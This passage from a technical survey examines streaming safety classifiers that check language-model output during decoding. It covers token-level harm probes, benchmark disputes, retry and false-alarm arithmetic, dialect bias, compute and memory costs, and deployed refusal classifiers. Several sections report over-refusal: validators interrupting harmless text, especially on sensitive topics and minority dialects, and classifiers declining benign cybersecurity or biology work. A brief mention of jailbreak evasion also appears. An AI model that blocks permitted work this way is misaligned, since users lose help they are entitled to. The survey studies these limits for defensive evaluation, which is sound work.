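The whole-answer classifiers missed little on fragments but raised many false alarms, even though Li and colleagues counted an answer as flagged only after ten tokens had scored high. Some of the extra false alarms come from checking each answer repeatedly, since every check is another chance to make a mistake.

The prompts may also explain some of it. Flagging every answer to a harmful prompt in FineHarm would miss only 1.2% of the harmful answers but wrongly flag 37.5% of the harmless ones. The larger whole-answer classifier had almost the same error rates on fragments, so it may have been judging mainly the prompt. SCM made far fewer false alarms, so it must have used the answers as well.

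SCM stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. On average, it had read 18% of the answer when it stopped. Li and colleagues scored only the verdict on each answer, so these figures don't measure whether SCM stopped at the right word. Precise labels improved the verdict score modestly. The 1.5-billion-parameter monitor scored 97.9 out of 100 with content-word labels and 95.4 when the researchers marked every token of a harmful answer as harmful.

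The monitor did much worse on data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, the larger version missed 57% of harmful texts, and more than half of its alarms were false. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups, it missed 31% of harmful texts and flagged 25% of harmless ones. The low error rates in the table therefore apply to answers like those in its training data.

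### Finding where harm begins

Qwen3Guard-Stream, a family of guard models released in 2025, was trained on labels based partly on an estimate of the value function. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) cut off each unsafe training answer after every token and had several language models continue it. A token could be labeled as the start of harm only if a whole-answer guard rated at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial. That share estimates one minus the value function, although the continuations come from different models than the one whose output a decoder would filter.

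A further condition removes much of this foresight. A larger model also had to judge the text up to that token unsafe as it stood, without guessing what would follow. The Qwen Team added this condition because models may continue a dangerous request harmfully even when the last word was harmless, which would make that word look like the cause. The guard therefore learns from these labels to recognise harm once it has begun, so a decoder that uses it will often need rollback.

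The guard flags an answer only after two unsafe or controversial tokens in a row, which filters out isolated errors. SCM counts flagged tokens anywhere in the answer, so a few scattered mistakes are enough to stop a long answer.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, tested how well these systems locate the start of harmful content. Human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM both tended to intervene before that token, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overreacting to keywords.

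Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they chose answers in which the unsafe passage was easy to locate. Flagging an answer early also isn't necessarily a mistake during decoding, because rejecting the opening of an answer that would become unsafe is not a false rejection. The test would need to include safe answers with similar openings to show whether validators were predicting unsafe text or flagging too much.

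Their own method, NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. It takes the activations of a guard trained on whole answers and uses a network called a sparse autoencoder to break them down into many separate features. It then finds 32 features that are more active in unsafe examples and computes the risk score at each token as a weighted sum of them.

NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 0.843 on three sets of answers, compared with 0.770 for the best of the other streaming guards. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are unsafe with the share of unsafe answers that the guard flags, and a perfect score is 1. But the lead came almost entirely from one set, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 0.888 and the best competitor scored 0.637. On BeaverTails, NExT-Guard scored 0.812, below Qwen3Guard-Stream's 0.846.

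### Reading the generating model's activations

A streaming guard can also use the activations of the model that is writing the answer, as Einbinder and colleagues' probe does. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) adds a small classifier, trained on both token and sentence labels, to a chat model's last layer, where it runs alongside next-token prediction. The paper reports the best results at the time on two safety tests, XSTest and SafeRLHF, with 99% fewer parameters than Llama Guard and a delay of less than a millisecond. ShieldHead detects risks in the text written so far, so these results don't show how well it would predict a harmful ending.

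SingProbe, a more recent system described by Ant Group's Sing Team (2026) in *SingProbe Technical Report*, reads activations from three layers. The team trained it with only one safety label per answer. If every token inherited that label, the harmless opening of an unsafe answer would count as unsafe. Training avoids much of this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest predicted risk. These are usually the harmful parts of an unsafe answer, so its opening has little influence. The same weighting makes training on safe answers concentrate on correcting the most likely false alarms. Early in training, when the predictions are still unreliable, all tokens count about equally.

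The Sing Team also argue that existing tests make streaming detection look too easy, because most unsafe answers become harmful near the start and a guard can do well by reacting to the request. The team inspected FineHarm by hand and found many errors in its word labels. Their test, SingStreamBench, has 210 manually verified examples, including refusals of harmful requests, safe openings with safe endings, and disclaimers followed by harmful content.

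The table gives the ROC-AUC for ranking single tokens by risk.

| Validator | FineHarm | SingStreamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters, strict setting | 0.955 | 0.868 |
| Probe trained with equal weight on every token | 0.947 | 0.918 |
| Probe trained with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ method | 0.956 | 0.953 |
| SingProbe | 0.955 | 0.960 |

The four validators are nearly equal on FineHarm but differ clearly on SingStreamBench, which suggests that safe openings are the harder part of the problem. The three probes share the same training data and design, so comparing them mainly shows the effect of the weighting. The comparison with Qwen3Guard-Stream is less fair because Kimi-K2.6 helped label SingProbe's training data and also marked where harm begins in the benchmark, so SingProbe may have learned some of Kimi-K2.6's labeling tendencies.

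### Predicting harm and removing risky branches

The Sing Team directly tested whether SingProbe's score predicts unsafe continuations, using 500 openings annotated as safe. They recorded the score at the end of each opening, then had the model write eight continuations, which a separate guard model judged. Overall, 12% of the continuations were unsafe. The rate was about 2% for the openings with the lowest scores and 43% for those with the highest.

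The score therefore helps predict how a text will end. Still, 57% of the continuations in the riskiest group were safe, so rejecting all those openings would mostly interrupt safe texts. The prompts may explain some of the pattern, because 350 of the openings came from unsafe examples and 150 from safe ones. A score that detected only dangerous requests would show a similar rise.

A second experiment simulated how a decoder could use the score. The Sing Team chose 16 openings that each had both safe and unsafe continuations, and sampled 24 branches of 64 tokens from each opening. They scored all 384 branches and continued each one eight times, producing 3,072 finished texts.

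| Branches removed | Unsafe continuations among the rest |
|---|---|
| Any share, at random | about 76% |
| The half that SingProbe scored as most unsafe | 53% |
| The 90% that SingProbe scored as most unsafe | about 22% |

Removing the half of the branches that SingProbe scored worst was about as effective as removing the half that actually produced the most unsafe continuations. This was a fairly easy test, because SingProbe only had to separate branches that almost always ended badly from the others. If 76% of all continuations are unsafe and 53% of those from the better half are, the rate in the worse half must be about 99%. SingProbe ranked the better branches less accurately. With 90% of the branches removed, a perfect ranking would have brought the unsafe share close to zero.

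The test is very small because its 3,072 texts come from only 16 openings. Continuations of the same opening resemble each other, so they carry far less information than texts from 3,072 different prompts would. The Sing Team selected openings for which three to five of the first eight continuations (38% to 63%) were unsafe, yet 76% of the later continuations were unsafe. The team don't explain this gap, but the new branches may have differed from the original continuations in some way.

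If the ranking pooled all 384 branches, part of the improvement could come from dropping the most dangerous prompts, which a decoder can't do because it chooses only among branches for the prompt it has. The simulation's single cut is also simpler than SafeBeam's repeated cuts. The simulation supports using predictive scores to choose between branches, but over half of the continuations were still unsafe after the 50% cut.

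Some kinds of harm are harder to predict. For SingProbe-Med, a related system for medical advice, the Sing Team trained signals to detect answers heading towards errors such as a wrong dose. The detector caught 52% of harmful answers when its threshold allowed false alarms on at most 10% of acceptable ones, and 12% when the limit was 1%. In 55% of the harmful answers with an identifiable point of error, the system first intervened at or before that point.

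Detecting an error also doesn't guarantee a correction. When SingProbe-Med flags an error, it shifts the next-token probabilities away from tokens favoured by a model trained on medical mistakes. This turned 12.6% of erroneous answers into safe ones and another 12.5% into answers of uncertain safety. It also made 1.8% of safe answers erroneous or uncertain.

### From error rates to unsafe outputs

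A validator's error rates don't determine how safe its output will be, because that also depends on how many candidates are unsafe. If p is the share of unsafe candidates, m the share of these that the validator misses and f the share of safe candidates it rejects, then

unsafe share of accepted candidates = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

The next table applies this to 10,000 candidates and a validator that misses 10% of violations and wrongly rejects 5% of safe candidates.

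| Unsafe candidates | Unsafe ones accepted | Safe ones accepted | Unsafe share of accepted | Safe share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9,405 | 0.1% | 85% |
| 20% | 200 | 7,600 | 2.6% | 18% |
| 90% | 900 | 950 | 49% | 0.6% |

On ordinary prompts, almost all of the accepted text is safe, but most rejections are mistakes. On dangerous prompts, nearly every rejection is correct, but about half of the accepted text is unsafe.

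A validator's misses do more harm when the system retries after a rejection. Suppose 90% of a model's answers to a prompt are unsafe. A system that checks one finished answer and refuses if it fails will release an unsafe answer 9% of the time. If the system keeps generating answers until one passes, this rises to 49%, because each retry can let another unsafe answer through. If it refuses after three failed tries, the figure is 22%. The same problem arises when a decoder refills its beam, so limiting the number of tries improves safety as well as reducing computation.

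False rejections add up over many checks, as MemFree's false matches do. If each of 50 independent checks had a 1% chance of rejecting a safe text, they would interrupt about 39% of safe texts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). But real checks aren't independent, because each partial text contains nearly all of the previous one. A classifier that accepts a recipe after 20 tokens will probably accept it after 21, and one that rejects a text because of a medical term may keep rejecting it as more tokens are added.

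Suppose 2% of safe texts concern a sensitive subject and have a 50% chance of rejection at each check, while the rest are never rejected. The average rejection rate is still 1% per check, but the validator interrupts only about 2% of safe texts in total. Texts on that subject are almost certain to be interrupted, so the errors fall on the users who write about it. Conformal calibration accounts for this dependence between checks because it sets the threshold using whole answers.

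Correlated errors also limit the benefit of repeated checks. If a validator missed 10% of violations and its errors were independent, only one violation in 100,000 would get past five checks. But if the validator can't detect a certain kind of harm, every check will miss it. Adding a different type of validator then helps more than checking again with the same one.

### Why published scores disagree

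F1 also depends on how common unsafe text is. A guard that flags everything scores 0.67 if half of the answers in a test are unsafe, but only 0.10 if 5% are. The Sing Team tested SingProbe on answers that a model generated freely, most of which were safe. This helps explain why its average F1 was only 0.65, although its verdicts were correct for 96% of answers. The other three detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.60. The reference label for each detector was the majority vote of the other three, so these scores measure agreement between guards as much as accuracy.

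SingProbe also flagged only 0.01% of answers to ordinary questions from five datasets. But these questions cover subjects such as mathematics and programming, and they are an easy test, like the ordinary questions in the DIESEL experiments.

Independent audits of streaming guards would be useful because most available comparisons come from the developers of competing systems. Published F1 scores can differ widely even for older guards that judge whole answers.

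| Guard and test | Qwen Team | Fang and colleagues | Sing Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Llama Guard 3, SafeRLHF | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Llama Guard 3, XSTest | 0.90 | not tested | 0.90 |
| WildGuard, XSTest | 0.95 | not tested | 0.59 |

The three teams' scores for Llama Guard 3 agree on BeaverTails but not on SafeRLHF. The Sing Team's SafeRLHF scores are much higher for other guards too, so the team probably used different examples or labels from that collection. On XSTest, two teams' scores agree for Llama Guard 3 but differ by 36 points for WildGuard, which suggests that they ran WildGuard differently. A gap of one or two points between guards in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

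Results on ordinary prompts also overstate how well a validator would protect against people who deliberately try to get around it.

### Human ratings and minority dialects

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that after strong measures to reduce toxicity, human raters often disagreed with the automatic scorer about the texts it still rated as highly toxic. This is expected, because when little toxic text remains, a larger share of the scorer's alarms will be false. A developer who keeps tightening a filter until the automatic score reaches zero may therefore end up removing mostly harmless text.

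Welbl and colleagues also found that these measures made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues found similar damage for African American English and text that mentions minority identities. They traced it to the training data for toxicity classifiers, in which harmless dialect words and names of minority groups tend to appear in text labelled toxic.

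Both studies used older models and classifiers, so the size of the effect may have changed. But the risk applies to any validator trained on similar data, and frequent checking can increase it. If each check had a 1% chance of falsely rejecting standard English and a 2% chance of falsely rejecting a dialect, 50 independent checks would interrupt 39% of safe texts in standard English and 64% in the dialect. After each rejection, the decoder would also tend to choose wording that the validator accepts more readily, which could gradually shift the answer out of the dialect.

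Newer guards cover more languages, but not equally. The Qwen Team say that Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages make up 94% of the training data for the version that judges whole answers. Arabic makes up less than 5%. To fill gaps, the team used machine translation, which may produce mostly standard forms of a language. The whole-answer version also helped label the data for the streaming version.

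*SalamahBench* (2026) evaluates the safety of Arabic language models by dialect and uses the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard to classify text. If Qwen3Guard is less accurate for some dialects, its errors could be mistaken for differences in the models' safety.

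## Computing cost and what deployed systems do

Each check takes computation, and so does every candidate the decoder generates and then discards. This computation affects how many users a server can handle and how soon each one sees the first words of an answer.

### A model of the cost

The unit here is a pass, the computation a language model needs to process one new token of one partial text. Apart from reading the prompt, filtered beam search takes roughly

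total = K × (T + L) + C × M × v

K is the beam width, T is the length of the answer in tokens, and L is the number of steps that rollbacks discard. C is the number of checks, M is the number of candidates per check, and v is the compute needed to check one candidate, measured in passes. Refilling raises M, because if the validator accepts a fraction a of the candidates, the decoder needs K / a of them on average to fill the beam.

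A probe that reads a candidate's activations requires further computation, because the language model must process the candidate first. The decoder can reuse that forward pass at the next step if the probe accepts the candidate, but otherwise the pass is wasted. SafeBeam also wastes a pass on every candidate it discards.

Suppose an eight-billion-parameter model writes a 200-token answer with K = 4. The validator accepts 80% of candidates, so the decoder tries five to keep four, and rollbacks discard 20 steps. The validator could be a probe, which takes a thousandth of the compute of the main model's forward pass for each candidate, or a separate one-billion-parameter model, which takes an eighth of that pass for each token it reads.

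| Decoding | Language model | Validator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, no filter | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Sampling, then one check by the separate model | 200 | 25 | 225 |
| Beam search, no filter | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Beam search, probe at every token | 1,100 | 1 | 1,101 |
| Beam search, separate model at every token, with a cache | 880 | 138 | 1,018 |
| Beam search, separate model at every token, no cache | 880 | 13,800 | 14,700 |
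| Beam search, separate model every 20 tokens, no cache | 1,100 | 756 | 1,856 |

A separate validator model that caches its earlier calculations processes only the newest token of each candidate, while one without a cache must reprocess the whole answer so far at each check, about 100 tokens on average. Checking every 20 tokens avoids most of that computation, but the language model must then generate a whole block before the validator can reject it.

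The probe uses slightly more compute than the separate model with a cache, because the probe's 220 wasted passes exceed the 138 passes' worth of reading that the separate model does. The gap widens on dangerous prompts. If the validator accepts only 10% of candidates, the decoder must try 40 to keep four, and the total rises to about 8,800 passes with the probe and 1,980 with the cached model. A limit on the number of candidates the decoder tries caps this total.

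These totals measure computation, not time. A computer can read all the tokens of an existing text at once but must write new ones one at a time, so rereading takes less time than the table suggests.

In *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023) measured how the number of candidates affects speed. Their decoder uses a language model to score each candidate by how probable it makes a description of the goal, such as one listing words that the sentence should contain. Beam search considers the 2K most probable candidates at each step, and decoding time rose linearly with the number of candidates.

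Larger validators weren't always better. In the word-inclusion test, models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another ranked complete sentences well, although they were much smaller than the language models. Accuracy fell sharply on unfinished sentences, so checking at each step used extra computation to produce less reliable judgements.

A system can save computation by intervening only when it detects a problem. Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *SAFENUDGE*, describe a safeguard that steers the text only during a jailbreak. They report that it prevents between 28% and 37% of jailbreaks that would otherwise succeed and adds minimal delay. The system must still check every answer, so it saves computation on steering and replacing rejected candidates but not on detection.

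### Memory and batching

A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, needs about 131 kilobytes per token. A 1,000-token prompt therefore takes 131 megabytes, and a 200-token answer takes 26 megabytes. Four partial answers of that length would need 629 megabytes if each had its own copy of the prompt's cache, or 236 megabytes if they shared one copy.

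vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers, can reuse stored results for texts with the same opening, a feature called prefix caching. Rollback needs more memory still, because the decoder must either keep the results for earlier beams or compute them again.

Servers usually process many requests together in a batch, because loading the model's weights takes much of the time in each step and one load can serve many texts. Four beams may therefore take little longer than one on an idle machine, but on a busy server they occupy four places in the batch that other users' requests could have filled.

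The validator can also slow down the whole batch. According to vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, a custom filter runs at every step on all current requests. A slow filter could therefore delay users whose own requests don't need it.

Small tasks outside the language model also slow decoding. In *vLLM's V1 Engine Architecture*, vLLM maintainer simon-mo listed converting tokens back into text and moving the chosen tokens from the GPU into Python among the time-consuming parts of each step. GPUs are now so fast that they often wait for the CPU. A validator that works on text needs both operations for every candidate it checks, including those the decoder discards.

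### When users can see the text

Most chat services stream their answers, showing each word as the model generates it. Beam search makes this difficult even without a filter, because the partial texts in the beam may differ from an early token onward, and any of them could become the final answer. The decoder can safely show only the opening that all of them share.

Rollback delays the text further. If the decoder can go back at most 20 tokens, it must withhold the latest 20. At 50 tokens per second, that adds 0.4 seconds before the first word appears. If it can return to the prompt, it must withhold the whole answer, which takes four seconds for 200 tokens. The system can instead show the text immediately and withdraw it if the validator later rejects it, but the user may have read it by then.

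A decoder that keeps one text and never revises a choice, such as DIESEL, avoids this delay because it can release each token as soon as the check is complete. The main advantage of beam search with rollback, recovering from a bad opening, therefore conflicts with fast streaming.

### Reported overheads

The table compares one figure from each of several studies.

| Method | Setting | Baseline | Reported cost |
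|---|---|---|---|
| PICARD | Largest T5 model, SQL parser | Same model without the parser | 1.2 times the time |
| DIESEL | Llama 3, five candidate tokens | Ordinary decoding | 1.3 times the time |
| Value filter (Einbinder et al.) | HH-RLHF, 45% target | Same filter at a 5% target | 1.1 times the time per token |
| LLMSafeGuard | GPT-2 Medium, beam width 20 | Unfiltered model | 4.3 times the time |
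| AlignBeam | Three beams and a judge | Ordinary decoding | About 5 times the computation |
| InferenceGuard with critic | Alpaca, 128 samples per round | One unfiltered answer | 65 times the time |

Much of the variation in these figures comes from the baselines, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods by efficiency. InferenceGuard takes 65 times as long as generating a single answer but only 1.2 times as long as Best-of-200 with the same safety budget. The value filter's figure measures only the effect of making an existing filter stricter, not the computation needed to add one.

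Checking candidates adds proportionally less time when the language model is larger and slower. With LLaMA-13b in the book test, LLMSafeGuard took only 1.5 times as long as the unfiltered model, though the narrower beam in that test contributed too. A filter can also look fast because it ends many answers early with a refusal.

Hardware and server load can also change the ratios. Tu and colleagues compared decoding speeds on one Nvidia A100 graphics card with 40 GB of memory, handling one request at a time with a beam width of five. This measures how long one user waits, but not how many other requests the server could handle in the meantime. An operator would need to measure the filter at the expected load and report results for ordinary and dangerous prompts separately.

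### Software support for beam search and custom rules

Filtering inside beam search needs software that supports both beam search and custom rules. vLLM now handles the two in different parts of the program.

In the redesign that simon-mo outlined, vLLM would drop beam search from its engine, the part that schedules requests and runs the model, and imitate it from outside. vLLM's code reference now places beam search in the layer that receives requests, while an earlier edition lists it as a separate module. The code turns each partial text into a new prompt, which the engine can process like any other request. According to a comment in the code, the engine currently reruns the encoder for every new beam if the model has a separate encoder.

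vLLM's scoring function divides a text's total log probability by its length by default. A short refusal therefore loses the advantage it would have under the plain sum.

Developers write custom rules as logits processors, which change the model's raw next-token scores, called logits, before the program converts them into probabilities. Setting a score to minus infinity rejects the token, as in PICARD. In version 1 of vLLM's engine, users can no longer supply their own processor with each request. Operators load processors when the server starts and can't add or replace them while it runs. Users can still include settings for a processor in a request if its author allows this, and a wrapper lets developers reuse older processors designed for single requests.

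Each vLLM processor must declare whether it can change which token has the highest score. If it declares that it can't, vLLM skips it at any step where all requests use greedy decoding. A safety filter that rejects tokens must therefore declare that it can, or it could be disabled by accident.

By default, vLLM returns log probabilities from before any logits processors act, so a beam search that selects candidates from these values could keep a token that a processor had just rejected. An operator can request the processed values instead, but these have been rescaled, which can change which text the search selects, as in the earlier example of *as* and *b*. It would be cleaner to keep the original log probabilities and have the search code call the validator itself. That code now runs outside the engine, so a developer can add the check without changing the engine.

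Version 1 also removed `best_of`, an option that generated several answers and returned the best, because few people used it. Developers can still request several answers and rank them in their own code.

Hugging Face's Transformers, a library widely used in research, still includes ordinary beam search. Hugging Face's *Generation* lists it among the methods in version 5.11.0. Some specialised versions are now on the Hugging Face Hub, the company's site for sharing models and code. One from Hugging Face performs constrained beam search, but its constraints force words into the text, such as the formal German "Sie" in a translation of "How old are you?" This version doesn't work with sampling.

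According to a forum answer in *Num_beam_groups removed in V5?*, the maintainers also moved group beam search, which encourages variety among the candidates, to the Hub. To use it, users must turn on an option that lets Transformers run code from the Hub. Anyone who builds a safety filter on this code should review it and pin it to a specific version, since it can change separately from the main library.

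Older research code may also need rewriting. Transformers 5.0 removed `BeamScorer`, a class that managed partial texts during beam search, according to a code comment in LM-Polygraph, a library that works with Transformers. LM-Polygraph has a workaround for the missing class but imports logits processors in the usual way. This suggests that filters for single tokens will be easier to update than filters that modify the search itself.

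Support extends beyond research software. NVIDIA's *Sampling* lists beam search, banned words and logits processors among the features of TensorRT-LLM, the company's program for running language models.

### Output classifiers in deployed services

Anthropic uses safety classifiers with several of its Claude models. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can decline a request before any output or stop the answer partway through. The response then carries the stop reason "refusal" and usually a policy category such as cyber or biology. Developers should discard any partial text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* adds that they must also reset the conversation, or the refusals will continue.

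Developers can also have Anthropic's system pass a declined request to another Claude model. If the application streams the answer, the second model continues from the text already sent. Otherwise, the system drops any partial text, and the second model answers from the prompt alone.

A decoder faces the same choice when it rolls back. Keeping the opening avoids withdrawing words the user has already read, but the second model has to continue an answer that was heading towards a violation. The two cases differ because the second model has its own next-token probabilities and safeguards.

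If the classifier declines a streamed request before any output, the user waits through the failed attempt before seeing the first words. If it stops an answer midway, Anthropic charges for the prompt and the text already sent. To avoid another likely refusal, the system can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour.

Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning can trigger the classifiers. As of September 2026, it reports low volumes of false positives in three categories: biology, help with building competing AI models, and requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning. It charges for refusals in these categories even when they come before any output, but it doesn't charge for such early refusals in the cyber and general categories, possibly because false positives are more common there.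 Anthropic gives no false positive rates for any category, and "low volumes" could mean few mistakes among all requests or few among the refusals, so readers can't compare it with the false rejection rates in the experiments.

Developers could measure the effect on their own users, but they would have to count refusals separately. Anthropic's system returns a refusal as a successful response, so ordinary error monitoring won't detect it.

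NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to language model applications, lets developers choose between safety and speed. By default, it checks the complete answer before the user sees anything, according to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*. In streaming mode, it checks the answer in chunks. NVIDIA suggests chunks of 200 to 256 tokens when a check needs more context and 128 when speed matters more. Each check also includes the preceding 50 tokens by default, to catch violations that span chunks.

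NVIDIA's sample configuration sends tokens to the user immediately and checks them once a chunk of 200 is complete. At 50 tokens per second, a user could read for four seconds before the first check begins. If the check fails, the toolkit sends an error message, and the application must handle the text already on the screen. Checking chunk by chunk can keep unsafe content out of partial answers, as NVIDIA claims it does, only if the application holds each chunk until it passes.

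These interventions stop an answer, withhold it, flag it or give the request to another model, but none of them rejects candidates inside beam search. Some public services may still filter candidates during the search, since a company can do so without publishing its decoding procedure. A lack of public examples also wouldn't be evidence that the method fails, because a filter can work well in tests and still be too expensive to run or too slow for streaming.

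Monitoring a single sampled answer could take much less computation than beam search. Suppose the separate one-billion-parameter model monitors sampled 200-token answers and stops 5% of them halfway. A second model, the same size as the one that wrote them, then rewrites the stopped answers from the start. On average, writing takes 205 passes per answer and checking takes about 26, for a total of 231. Beam search with the same validator took 1,018, more than four times as many, mostly because it kept four partial texts for every user, including the 95% whose answers needed no correction.
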